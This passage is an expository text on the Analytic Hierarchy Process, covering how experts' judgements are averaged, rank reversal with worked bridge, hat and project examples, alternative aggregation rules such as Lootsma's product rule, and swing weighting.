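A shorter questionnaire gives less accurate weights as well as fewer checks. The table shows the typical error in the estimated ratio between two middling objects out of ten, using least squares on logarithms. It assumes that the expert's errors are independent and similar to those estimated for the engineer, so that a typical answer is off by a factor of 1.65.

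| Questions asked | Number | Checks | Typical error in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 45 | 36 | factor of 1.25 |
| Best-worst method | 17 | 8 | factor of 1.65 |
| One object against each of the others | 9 | 0 | factor of 2.0 |

In the best-worst method, two routes link each pair of objects that are neither best nor worst, one through the best object and one through the worst. Each route gives an estimate by multiplying two answers, and averaging the two estimates reduces the error to that of a single answer. Adding more objects doesn't reduce the error further, whereas in a full matrix every new object provides another route.

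This comparison assumes that people answer the 45th question as carefully as the first. Ishizaka and Siraj note that people are more likely to lose concentration as the number of objects grows, and a respondent to an online survey may stop partway. Szádoczki and colleagues have therefore worked out, for up to six objects, which sets of questions give weights closest on average to those from a full matrix. They also ordered the questions so that, whenever a respondent stops, the questions answered so far are as close as possible to the best set.

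Other researchers would ask more questions. *How relevant is the lack of reciprocity in pairwise comparisons?* (2016) points out that even a full questionnaire asks for only half of the matrix and that the reciprocal questions may also provide useful information. With four criteria, that would mean 12 questions instead of 6, which is little extra work for a decision about a bridge. With fifty contingencies, it would mean 2,450, and the analyst has to leave most of them out.

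Sometimes the analyst doesn't choose which pairs are compared. At the 2010 Chess Olympiad, 149 teams played 11 rounds, so only 810 of the 11,026 possible pairs of teams met. The two main methods can still rank all 149 teams because a chain of matches connects any two of them.

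## From weights to a decision

A city choosing a bridge may ask several engineers for their judgements, and must then choose between designs that are good at different things. In both steps the analyst combines numbers from different matrices, but the transitivity rule applies only within one matrix.

### Averaging the experts

The analyst can average the experts' matrices entry by entry and calculate weights from the result, or calculate each expert's weights and average those.

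Analysts usually take the geometric mean of the experts' entries because it keeps the matrix reciprocal, which the ordinary average does not. Answers of 2 and 8 average 5, but their reciprocals average about 0.31, whereas the reciprocal of 5 is 0.2. Saaty (2013), in *On the Measurement of Intangibles*, recalls that he and Janos Aczél proved in 1983 that the geometric mean is the only suitable average.

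The result needs one more condition, which Bozóki and Csató state: multiplying every expert's answer by the same number must multiply the group's answer by that number too. Among means that transform the answers, average them and transform them back, only the power means meet this condition. For two answers x and y they have the form

((x^p + y^p)/2)^(1/p)

The mean of x and y with power p is the ordinary average when p = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Replacing x and y with their reciprocals turns the mean with power p into the reciprocal of the mean with power −p. Opposite entries in the group's matrix are therefore reciprocals for all answers only if p = −p, that is, only if p = 0.

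Without the extra condition, other averages also keep the entries reciprocal. The analyst could turn the answers 2 and 8 into shares of 2/3 and 8/9, average them to 7/9, and get a ratio of 3.5, with 2/7 in the opposite cell. But if both engineers doubled their answers, the group's answer would rise to about 6.7 instead of doubling to 7, as one would expect of ratios.

When an analyst averages the experts' matrices, the eigenvector method can give first place to an object that no expert ranked first. In an example that Bozóki and Csató reproduce, two experts compare five objects and judge most pairs equally important. The first expert judges object 1 twice as important as object 3, object 2 twice as important as object 4, and object 3 twice as important as object 5. The second expert gives the same answers with objects 3 and 5 exchanged. The table shows the eigenvector weights in per cent.

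| Object | First expert | Second expert | Averaged matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 23.1 | 22.7 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 20.3 | 17.2 | 18.4 |
| 4 | 17.0 | 17.0 | 17.4 |
| 5 | 17.2 | 20.3 | 18.4 |

Object 1 ranks first for both experts and in the average of their weights, but object 2 ranks first in the averaged matrix. Each expert's matrix has a CR of only about 0.05, so Saaty's test does not flag either one.

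Object 1 leads for each expert because the eigenvector method gives more weight to wins over strong opponents. For the first expert, object 1 beats object 3, which beats object 5, and for the second it beats object 5, which beats object 3. Averaging cancels the disagreement over objects 3 and 5, so neither is a strong opponent. Object 1 then has two wins of √2 (about 1.41), while object 2 still has one win of 2 and a tie. The products of these values are equal, but the eigenvector method adds them, and object 2 moves ahead because its sum is 3 and object 1's is 2.83.

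The geometric mean method ties objects 1 and 2 in all three matrices. It multiplies entries along rows, and averaging the matrices geometrically multiplies entries across experts. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the analyst gets the same weights by averaging the matrices first or by averaging the experts' weights afterward, provided that both averages are geometric. Bozóki and Csató attribute the eigenvector method's failure to its right-left asymmetry and note that nobody has yet studied how often the failure occurs.

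Averaging makes matrices look more consistent. In the example, the CR falls from about 0.05 to 0.02. On a logarithmic scale, each triad's mismatch in the averaged matrix is the average of the experts' mismatches, so mismatches in opposite directions partly cancel. If five engineers make independent errors and each is typically off by a factor of 1.65, the averaged answers are typically off by a factor of about 1.25. This improves accuracy if the engineers were trying to estimate the same thing.

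Averaging people's comparisons can hide their disagreement. Suppose one engineer thinks safety is 4 times as important as cost, another thinks cost is 4 times as important as safety, and their other judgments are also reciprocals of each other. The geometric mean of their matrices consists entirely of ones. It is perfectly consistent and gives all the criteria equal weight, which neither engineer believes is right. An analyst who calculates each engineer's weights first will see the disagreement.

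Members of a group may also differ in power. Lootsma lets the analyst weight each member's answers, for example by the size of the state or constituency the member represents. He had the impression that analysts underestimate the power game in groups, and thought this might explain why decision makers sometimes reject a formal method's advice.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four reasonable conditions at once. Saaty reports that the geometric mean meets all four when people state the strength of their preferences. But one person's strong preference can then outweigh a majority. If two people say that A is 2 times as good as B and a third says that B is 9 times as good as A, the group's ratio of A to B is the cube root of 4/9, or about 0.76, so B wins. This is defensible if the third person really has the stronger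 preference, but less so if that person just uses bigger numbers.

### Multiply by the criterion weight and add

To choose between alternatives, the expert compares them under each criterion in turn, and each of these matrices gives the alternatives a set of weights that sum to 1. The AHP then multiplies each alternative's weight under a criterion by the weight of that criterion, and adds the products:

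score of alternative i = sum over criteria k of (weight of criterion k) × (weight of i under k)

This step is called hierarchical composition. If a criterion has sub-criteria, the analyst first multiplies the weights down the hierarchy. A sub-criterion with 60 per cent of the weight of a criterion that has 55 per cent of the total gets 33 per cent of the total.

Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*, showed that this step can reverse a ranking. Their example has three alternatives, three criteria of equal weight and perfectly consistent matrices throughout. The ratios of A to B to C are 1 : 9 : 1 under the first criterion, 9 : 1 : 1 under the second and 8 : 9 : 1 under the third.

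| Alternative | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/11 | 9/11 | 8/18 | 0.45 |
| B | 9/11 | 1/11 | 9/18 | 0.47 |
| C | 1/11 | 1/11 | 1/18 | 0.08 |

B wins narrowly. A fourth alternative, D, is then added as an exact copy of B. No earlier judgement changes, and the larger matrices are also perfectly consistent.

| Alternative | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Score |
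|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/20 | 9/12 | 8/27 | 0.37 |
| B | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.29 |
| C | 1/20 | 1/12 | 1/27 | 0.06 |
| D | 9/20 | 1/12 | 9/27 | 0.29 |

A now beats B. Analysts call this rank reversal, and it happens because normalisation rescales the weights under each criterion to sum to 1. Adding D, a copy of B, cuts B's lead over A on the first criterion from 8/11 to 8/20, but cuts A's lead over B on the second only from 8/11 to 8/12. The first lead shrinks more because D, like B, scores high on the first criterion and so adds more to the total there.

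Transitivity prevents reversals within a single matrix. The weights of a consistent matrix reproduce every judged ratio, so adding or removing an object can't change the ratios between the others. In an inconsistent matrix, the order can reverse. Kang and Stam, in *PAHAP* (1994), give a circular example in which the first object is 3 times as good as the second, the second 9 times as good as the third, and the third 9 times as good as the first. The eigenvector gives the first object 22 per cent of the weight and the second 46 per cent. Removing the third object reverses their order, giving the first 75 per cent and the second 25 per cent.

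With several criteria, ranks can reverse even without copies of an alternative. Fedrizzi, Giove and Predella, in *Rank Reversal in AHP with consistent judgements*, simulated decisions with four alternatives, five criteria and consistent matrices, and removed one alternative each time. When the criteria had equal weights, the order of the remaining three changed in about 23 per cent of cases. That figure includes changes anywhere in the order, so the winner changed less often. Reversals became rarer as the weight was concentrated on fewer criteria, and they cannot occur when one criterion has all the weight. They were also rarer when the simulation averaged the judgements of five people.

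Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, argues that the whole debate rests on false precision because priority weights are only estimates, and that evidence treating them as exact should be disregarded. B's original lead of 0.47 to 0.45 is small enough that an expert's errors could account for it. But adding the copy turns that lead into a deficit of 0.08 through arithmetic alone, and would do so even if someone had measured every ratio with an instrument.

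### Hats, employees and overpriced products

Saaty defended rank reversal as something sensible people do. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* (1991), he retells Corbin and Marley's story of a woman choosing between two hats in a small town. She is content with either until the shop assistant finds a second copy of one. She then buys the other to avoid meeting someone in the same hat.

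The story shows that a copy can matter, but it does not justify the arithmetic. Saaty's calculation for the hats uses two criteria, style and rareness, and the unique hat goes from being as rare as the other to being 6 times as rare. Because the judgements have changed, any method should allow the ranking to change, whereas no judgement changed in Belton and Gear's example.

A better example for Saaty, which he takes from Forman, involves no new judgements. Susan is better than Jack at everything except computing, but the company needs computer skills so badly that it values Jack more. Then it hires John, who also has computer skills, though weaker ones than Jack's, and Susan becomes more valuable than Jack. Here scarcity gives the criterion its value, so it makes sense to divide the criterion's weight among everyone who meets it.

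Whether it makes sense to divide a criterion's weight among the alternatives depends on the question. Kang and Stam imagine two applicants for one job who are equally good with computers. The AHP splits the weight for computer skills between them, as if each were half as useful because the other had applied. But the company will hire only one, so the other's skills don't affect how well the job gets done.

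Saaty also argued that his method explains how shoppers behave. In his example, product A is 5 times as good as B in quality, B is 3 times as good as A on price, and the two criteria have equal weight, so A leads by 0.542 to 0.458. Adding a product C that matches A in quality but is half as good on price changes the scores to 0.338 for A, 0.379 for B and 0.283 for C. B now leads, which Saaty explained by saying that C makes A look overpriced.

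But C costs more than A. In the same paper, Saaty describes a well-known marketing strategy for a shop that has trouble selling a $300 product next to a $150 one. The shop adds a similar product for $1,000, and shoppers then see the $300 product as good value and buy it. The AHP's calculation shifts toward the $150 product instead, because an expensive product of equal quality takes away half the credit for quality and little of the credit for price. People's rankings do reverse, but not in the direction this calculation predicts.

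Saaty offered two remedies for cases where rankings should not reverse. One is to rate each alternative against fixed categories, such as excellent, good and poor, instead of comparing the alternatives with each other. The other is the ideal mode, in which the analyst divides the weights under each criterion by the largest of them, so that the best alternative scores 1. Belton and Gear had recommended the same arithmetic. In their example, B scores 0.70 and A scores 0.67, and adding a copy of B changes neither score because the best score under each criterion stays the same.

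The software Expert Choice later offered both modes, the original "distributive" one for problems with scarcity and the ideal one for problems without it. Saaty, in *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*, accepts that the ranking of independent alternatives must stay the same when a new one is added, unless it changes the criteria and the judgements. The user therefore has to decide which kind of problem it is before seeing the result. Even when the two modes agree on the winner, they can give noticeably different margins. In the earlier example of a family choosing a house, the distributive mode gives the three houses 0.345, 0.369 and 0.285, and the ideal mode gives them 0.315, 0.383 and 0.302.

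### What a criterion weight measures

The ideal mode fails if the new alternative is the best on some criterion. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004) give an example of this in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, although they use it for a different purpose. The example has five sub-criteria, with overall weights of 33, 11, 11, 22.5 and 22.5 per cent. The second of two alternatives is slightly ahead. Then a third is added that is nearly 6 times as good as the first on the third sub-criterion and somewhat better than both on the fourth.

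| Method | First (before) | Second (before) | First (after) | Second (after) | Third (after) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights under each criterion sum to 1 | 0.477 | 0.523 | 0.346 | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| Best under each criterion scores 1 | 0.795 | 0.843 | 0.729 | 0.716 | 0.722 |
| Criterion weights adjusted | 0.477 | 0.523 | 0.283 | 0.311 | 0.406 |

With either of the first two methods, the first alternative overtakes the second, even in the ideal mode, because the new alternative changes what counts as "best". The ideal mode preserves the ranking only if the analyst keeps the old ideal fixed.

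The last row is Wedley and Wijnmalen's remedy, which follows from their account of what a criterion weight refers to. When the alternatives' weights under a criterion sum to 1, the unit is the total that all the alternatives offer on that criterion. The third sub-criterion's weight of 11 per cent therefore applies to the total offered by the first two alternatives. Adding the new alternative multiplies that total by 3.33, so the sub-criterion's weight must also be multiplied by 3.33. Wedley and Wijnmalen adjust all five weights this way and rescale them, which raises the third sub-criterion's weight to about 22 per cent. The second alternative then leads the first by the same ratio as before, and the new alternative clearly ranks first. If the original weights were right, the usual procedure reversed the order of the first two alternatives and also failed to rank the best alternative first.

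The same adjustment keeps B ahead in Belton and Gear's example, by 0.32 to 0.31.

Suppose one project pays 1 million in its first year and 9 million in its second, and another pays 5 million in each. Ignoring interest, they are equally good. If the analyst treats the years as criteria, normalises the payments within each year and weights the years equally, the projects score 0.40 and 0.60. The correct weights are proportional to the total paid in each year, 6 million and 14 million, so they are 30 and 70 per cent, and both projects then score 0.50. An expert might reasonably call the years "equally important" because a million is worth the same in either, but the weights have to reflect these totals.

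Finan and Hurley found in 2002 that a reversal can also occur when the analyst removes a sub-criterion on which all the alternatives tie. In Wedley and Wijnmalen's example, the alternatives tie on the first sub-criterion, which has 60 per cent of the weight of its main criterion. If the analyst deletes it and rescales the other two sub-criteria, their weights rise from 11 to 27.5 per cent each, and the first alternative then wins by 0.51 to 0.49. The main criterion should have lost weight instead, because the part of it that remains matters less. With only one level of criteria, removing a tied criterion never changes the order, since every alternative loses the same number of points and rescaling the remaining weights multiplies all the differences by the same factor.

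### Multiplying instead of adding

Lootsma avoids normalisation effects by replacing the sum with a product. The overall ratio of two alternatives is the product of their ratios under the criteria, each raised to the power of the criterion's weight. In Belton and Gear's example, the ratio of B to A is

(9 × 1/9 × 9/8)^(1/3) = 1.04

D does not appear in this calculation, and the column sums cancel. Barzilai and Golany proved that rank reversal can't occur with this rule when the judgements are consistent. Fedrizzi and colleagues tried a range of rules between the product and the sum, and found that reversals became steadily more common as the rule moved towards the sum.

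The rule also gives a definite meaning to the criterion weights that come from Lootsma's question about two imaginary designs. Suppose one is better on safety by δ steps of his geometric scale, the other is better on cost by δ steps, and the expert prefers the safer one by θ steps overall. If c and d are the weights of safety and cost and sum to 1, and γ is again the size of a step, the rule requires

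e^(γδc) × e^(−γδd) = e^(γθ)

so c − d = θ/δ, and the ratio of the weights is

c/d = (δ + θ)/(δ − θ)

If each gap is 4 steps and the safer design is preferable by 2 steps, safety has 6/2 = 3 times the weight of cost. The step size γ cancels, so the weights do not depend on how the analyst converts words into numbers, but they do rely on Lootsma's assumption that the answer would be the same for larger or smaller gaps.

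Multiplying can also give the wrong result. Ishizaka and colleagues cite a 1997 reply by Vargas in which only adding recovers the exact weights of the objects. For the two projects, multiplying the payments and taking the square root gives 3 for the first and 5 for the second, although both pay 10 million. Multiplying gives the more balanced project a higher score, which may be suitable when a high score on one criterion can't make up for a low score on another, but is wrong for amounts that simply add up. Neither rule is right for every decision.

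In a third approach, Kang and Stam compare two alternatives at a time across all the criteria, which keeps the others out of the calculation, and enter the results in a new comparison matrix. In one example, taken from Saaty, the first of three alternatives beats each of the others when only those two are compared. The usual method ranks it last, with 0.304 against 0.358 and 0.338, but their method ranks it first, with 0.383. However, their new matrix is slightly inconsistent, even though every matrix used to build it is consistent. In the new matrix, the first alternative is 1.18 times as good as the second, and the second is 1.07 times as good as the third. Multiplying these gives 1.26, but the matrix has the first alternative as 1.31 times as good as the third.

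### How important is cost?

James Dyer, a decision analyst who approached the AHP from utility theory, thought that rank reversal was a symptom of a deeper fault. In 1990 he called the AHP's results "arbitrary", because the expert judges the importance of the criteria without regard to the alternatives and the analyst then applies those weights to scores that depend on the alternatives. He extended this criticism to the version that rates alternatives one at a time, even though its rankings don't change when someone adds an alternative. Saaty answered that a method is not arbitrary merely because it departs from the axioms of utility theory.

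Dyer's argument that adding an alternative can reverse a ranking does not depend on the new alternative being a copy of an existing one. Kang and Stam reproduce an example, also used by Dyer, with four equally weighted criteria. The first three alternatives score 0.320, 0.336 and 0.344. When a fourth is added, the scores become 0.264, 0.243, 0.246 and 0.246, so the first alternative moves from last place to the top.

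His remedy is to measure the criterion weights and the scores over the same range. Under each criterion, the worst alternative gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the example, the first three alternatives then score 0.38, 0.50 and 0.56 with or without the fourth, because the fourth does not extend the range under any criterion. Critics, including Saaty, objected that this throws away the ratios the expert supplied.

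The remedy matters because, as Salo and Hämäläinen argued, the importance of a criterion depends on the range over which the alternatives differ. Suppose the city would pay up to 2 million to prevent one serious accident over the life of the bridge, and has two designs:

- The beam bridge costs 60 million, and engineers expect 15 serious accidents.
- The arch bridge costs 90 million, and they expect 5.

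The arch would prevent 10 accidents, which is worth 20 million to the city, but it costs 30 million more, so the city should choose the beam. The difference in cost matters 1.5 times as much as the difference in safety, which gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The beam is best on cost and worst on safety, so it scores 0.6 and the arch scores 0.4.

Suppose someone proposes a cable bridge that costs 120 million and is as safe as the arch. Nobody should choose it, since the arch is just as safe and costs less. But adding it doubles the range of costs, and the arch, now halfway between the cheapest and the most expensive bridge, scores 0.5 on cost instead of 0. With the old weights, the arch gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the beam still gets 0.6, and the city picks the wrong bridge. The weights should change because the difference between the best and worst cost is now 60 million, which matters 3 times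 as much as the difference in safety. With weights of 0.75 for cost and 0.25 for safety, the beam leads by 0.75 to 0.625.

The right answer to the question about importance rose from 1.5 to 3, even though the city's attitude to money and accidents stayed the same. An engineer who answers without knowing the designs probably has some range in mind, perhaps from earlier projects, but the analyst cannot tell which range.

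Swing weighting includes the range of each criterion in the question put to the expert. The analyst describes an imaginary design that has the worst value on every criterion, here costing 90 million with 15 accidents, and asks which criterion the expert would most like to swing from worst to best. That swing gets 100 points, and the expert gives the others points in proportion. In the example with two bridges, saving 30 million gets 100 points and preventing 10 accidents gets 67. When the cable bridge is added, the analyst has to ask again, and the swings get 100 and 33 points.

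Swing weighting still requires ratio judgements. An analyst can compare the swings in pairs, fill in a matrix and check it for transitivity. Asking about swings makes the question more definite, but that helps only if people pay attention to the ranges. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's internet experiment, the weights came out much the same whether or not the AHP questions showed the ranges, which gives some reason to doubt that people pay attention to them.

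### Other methods and actual choices

In the same experiment, the AHP with Saaty's scale gave a much larger ratio between the weights of the two most important criteria than four other methods did. If these were the only two criteria, those ratios would give the more important one about 79 per cent of the weight with the AHP and between 55 and 66 per cent with the others.

A gap of that size can change a decision. Suppose one design scores 1 on the more important criterion and 0 on the other, while a second scores 0.4 and 1. The first wins only if the more important criterion has more than 62.5 per cent of the weight. It wins with the AHP's weights but loses with weights at the lower end of the range from the other methods. This result supports the view that the AHP exaggerates, but agreement among the other four methods doesn't prove it, since those methods may share a bias towards equal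 weights.

Comparing the weights with people's actual preferences is a better test. In Huizingh and Vrolijk's study of rented rooms, the room ranked highest by AHP weights was the student's favourite about half the time. Guessing would succeed once in 25 times with the larger set of rooms and once in four with the smaller. The weights clearly carry information about what people like. It is harder to say how much of this success comes from the ratio questions, because equal weights might also identify many of the favourites when some rooms are better than others in most respects.

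In his own tests, Saaty compared the AHP's results with facts instead of preferences. He reports that an audience of about thirty people, agreeing on each answer, estimated the relative consumption of different drinks in the United States, and he cites the result as an example of the method's accuracy. In another test, ten chess grandmasters from the Soviet Union and the United States filled in questionnaires about a world championship match between Karpov and Korchnoi. He reports that the predicted numbers of games played, drawn and won were either exactly right or close enough to identify the winner.

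The chess test is the more interesting of the two because it uses a whole hierarchy of intangible factors, not just one matrix. But picking the winner of a two-player match is not hard, and Saaty doesn't compare the forecast with the score the same grandmasters would have predicted if asked directly. *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Holder, 1990) criticised Saaty's attempts to validate the method against physical laws. The drinks test has the same limit as the distance and light tests, and it also involves no criterion weights, which a city needs to trade off accidents against money.
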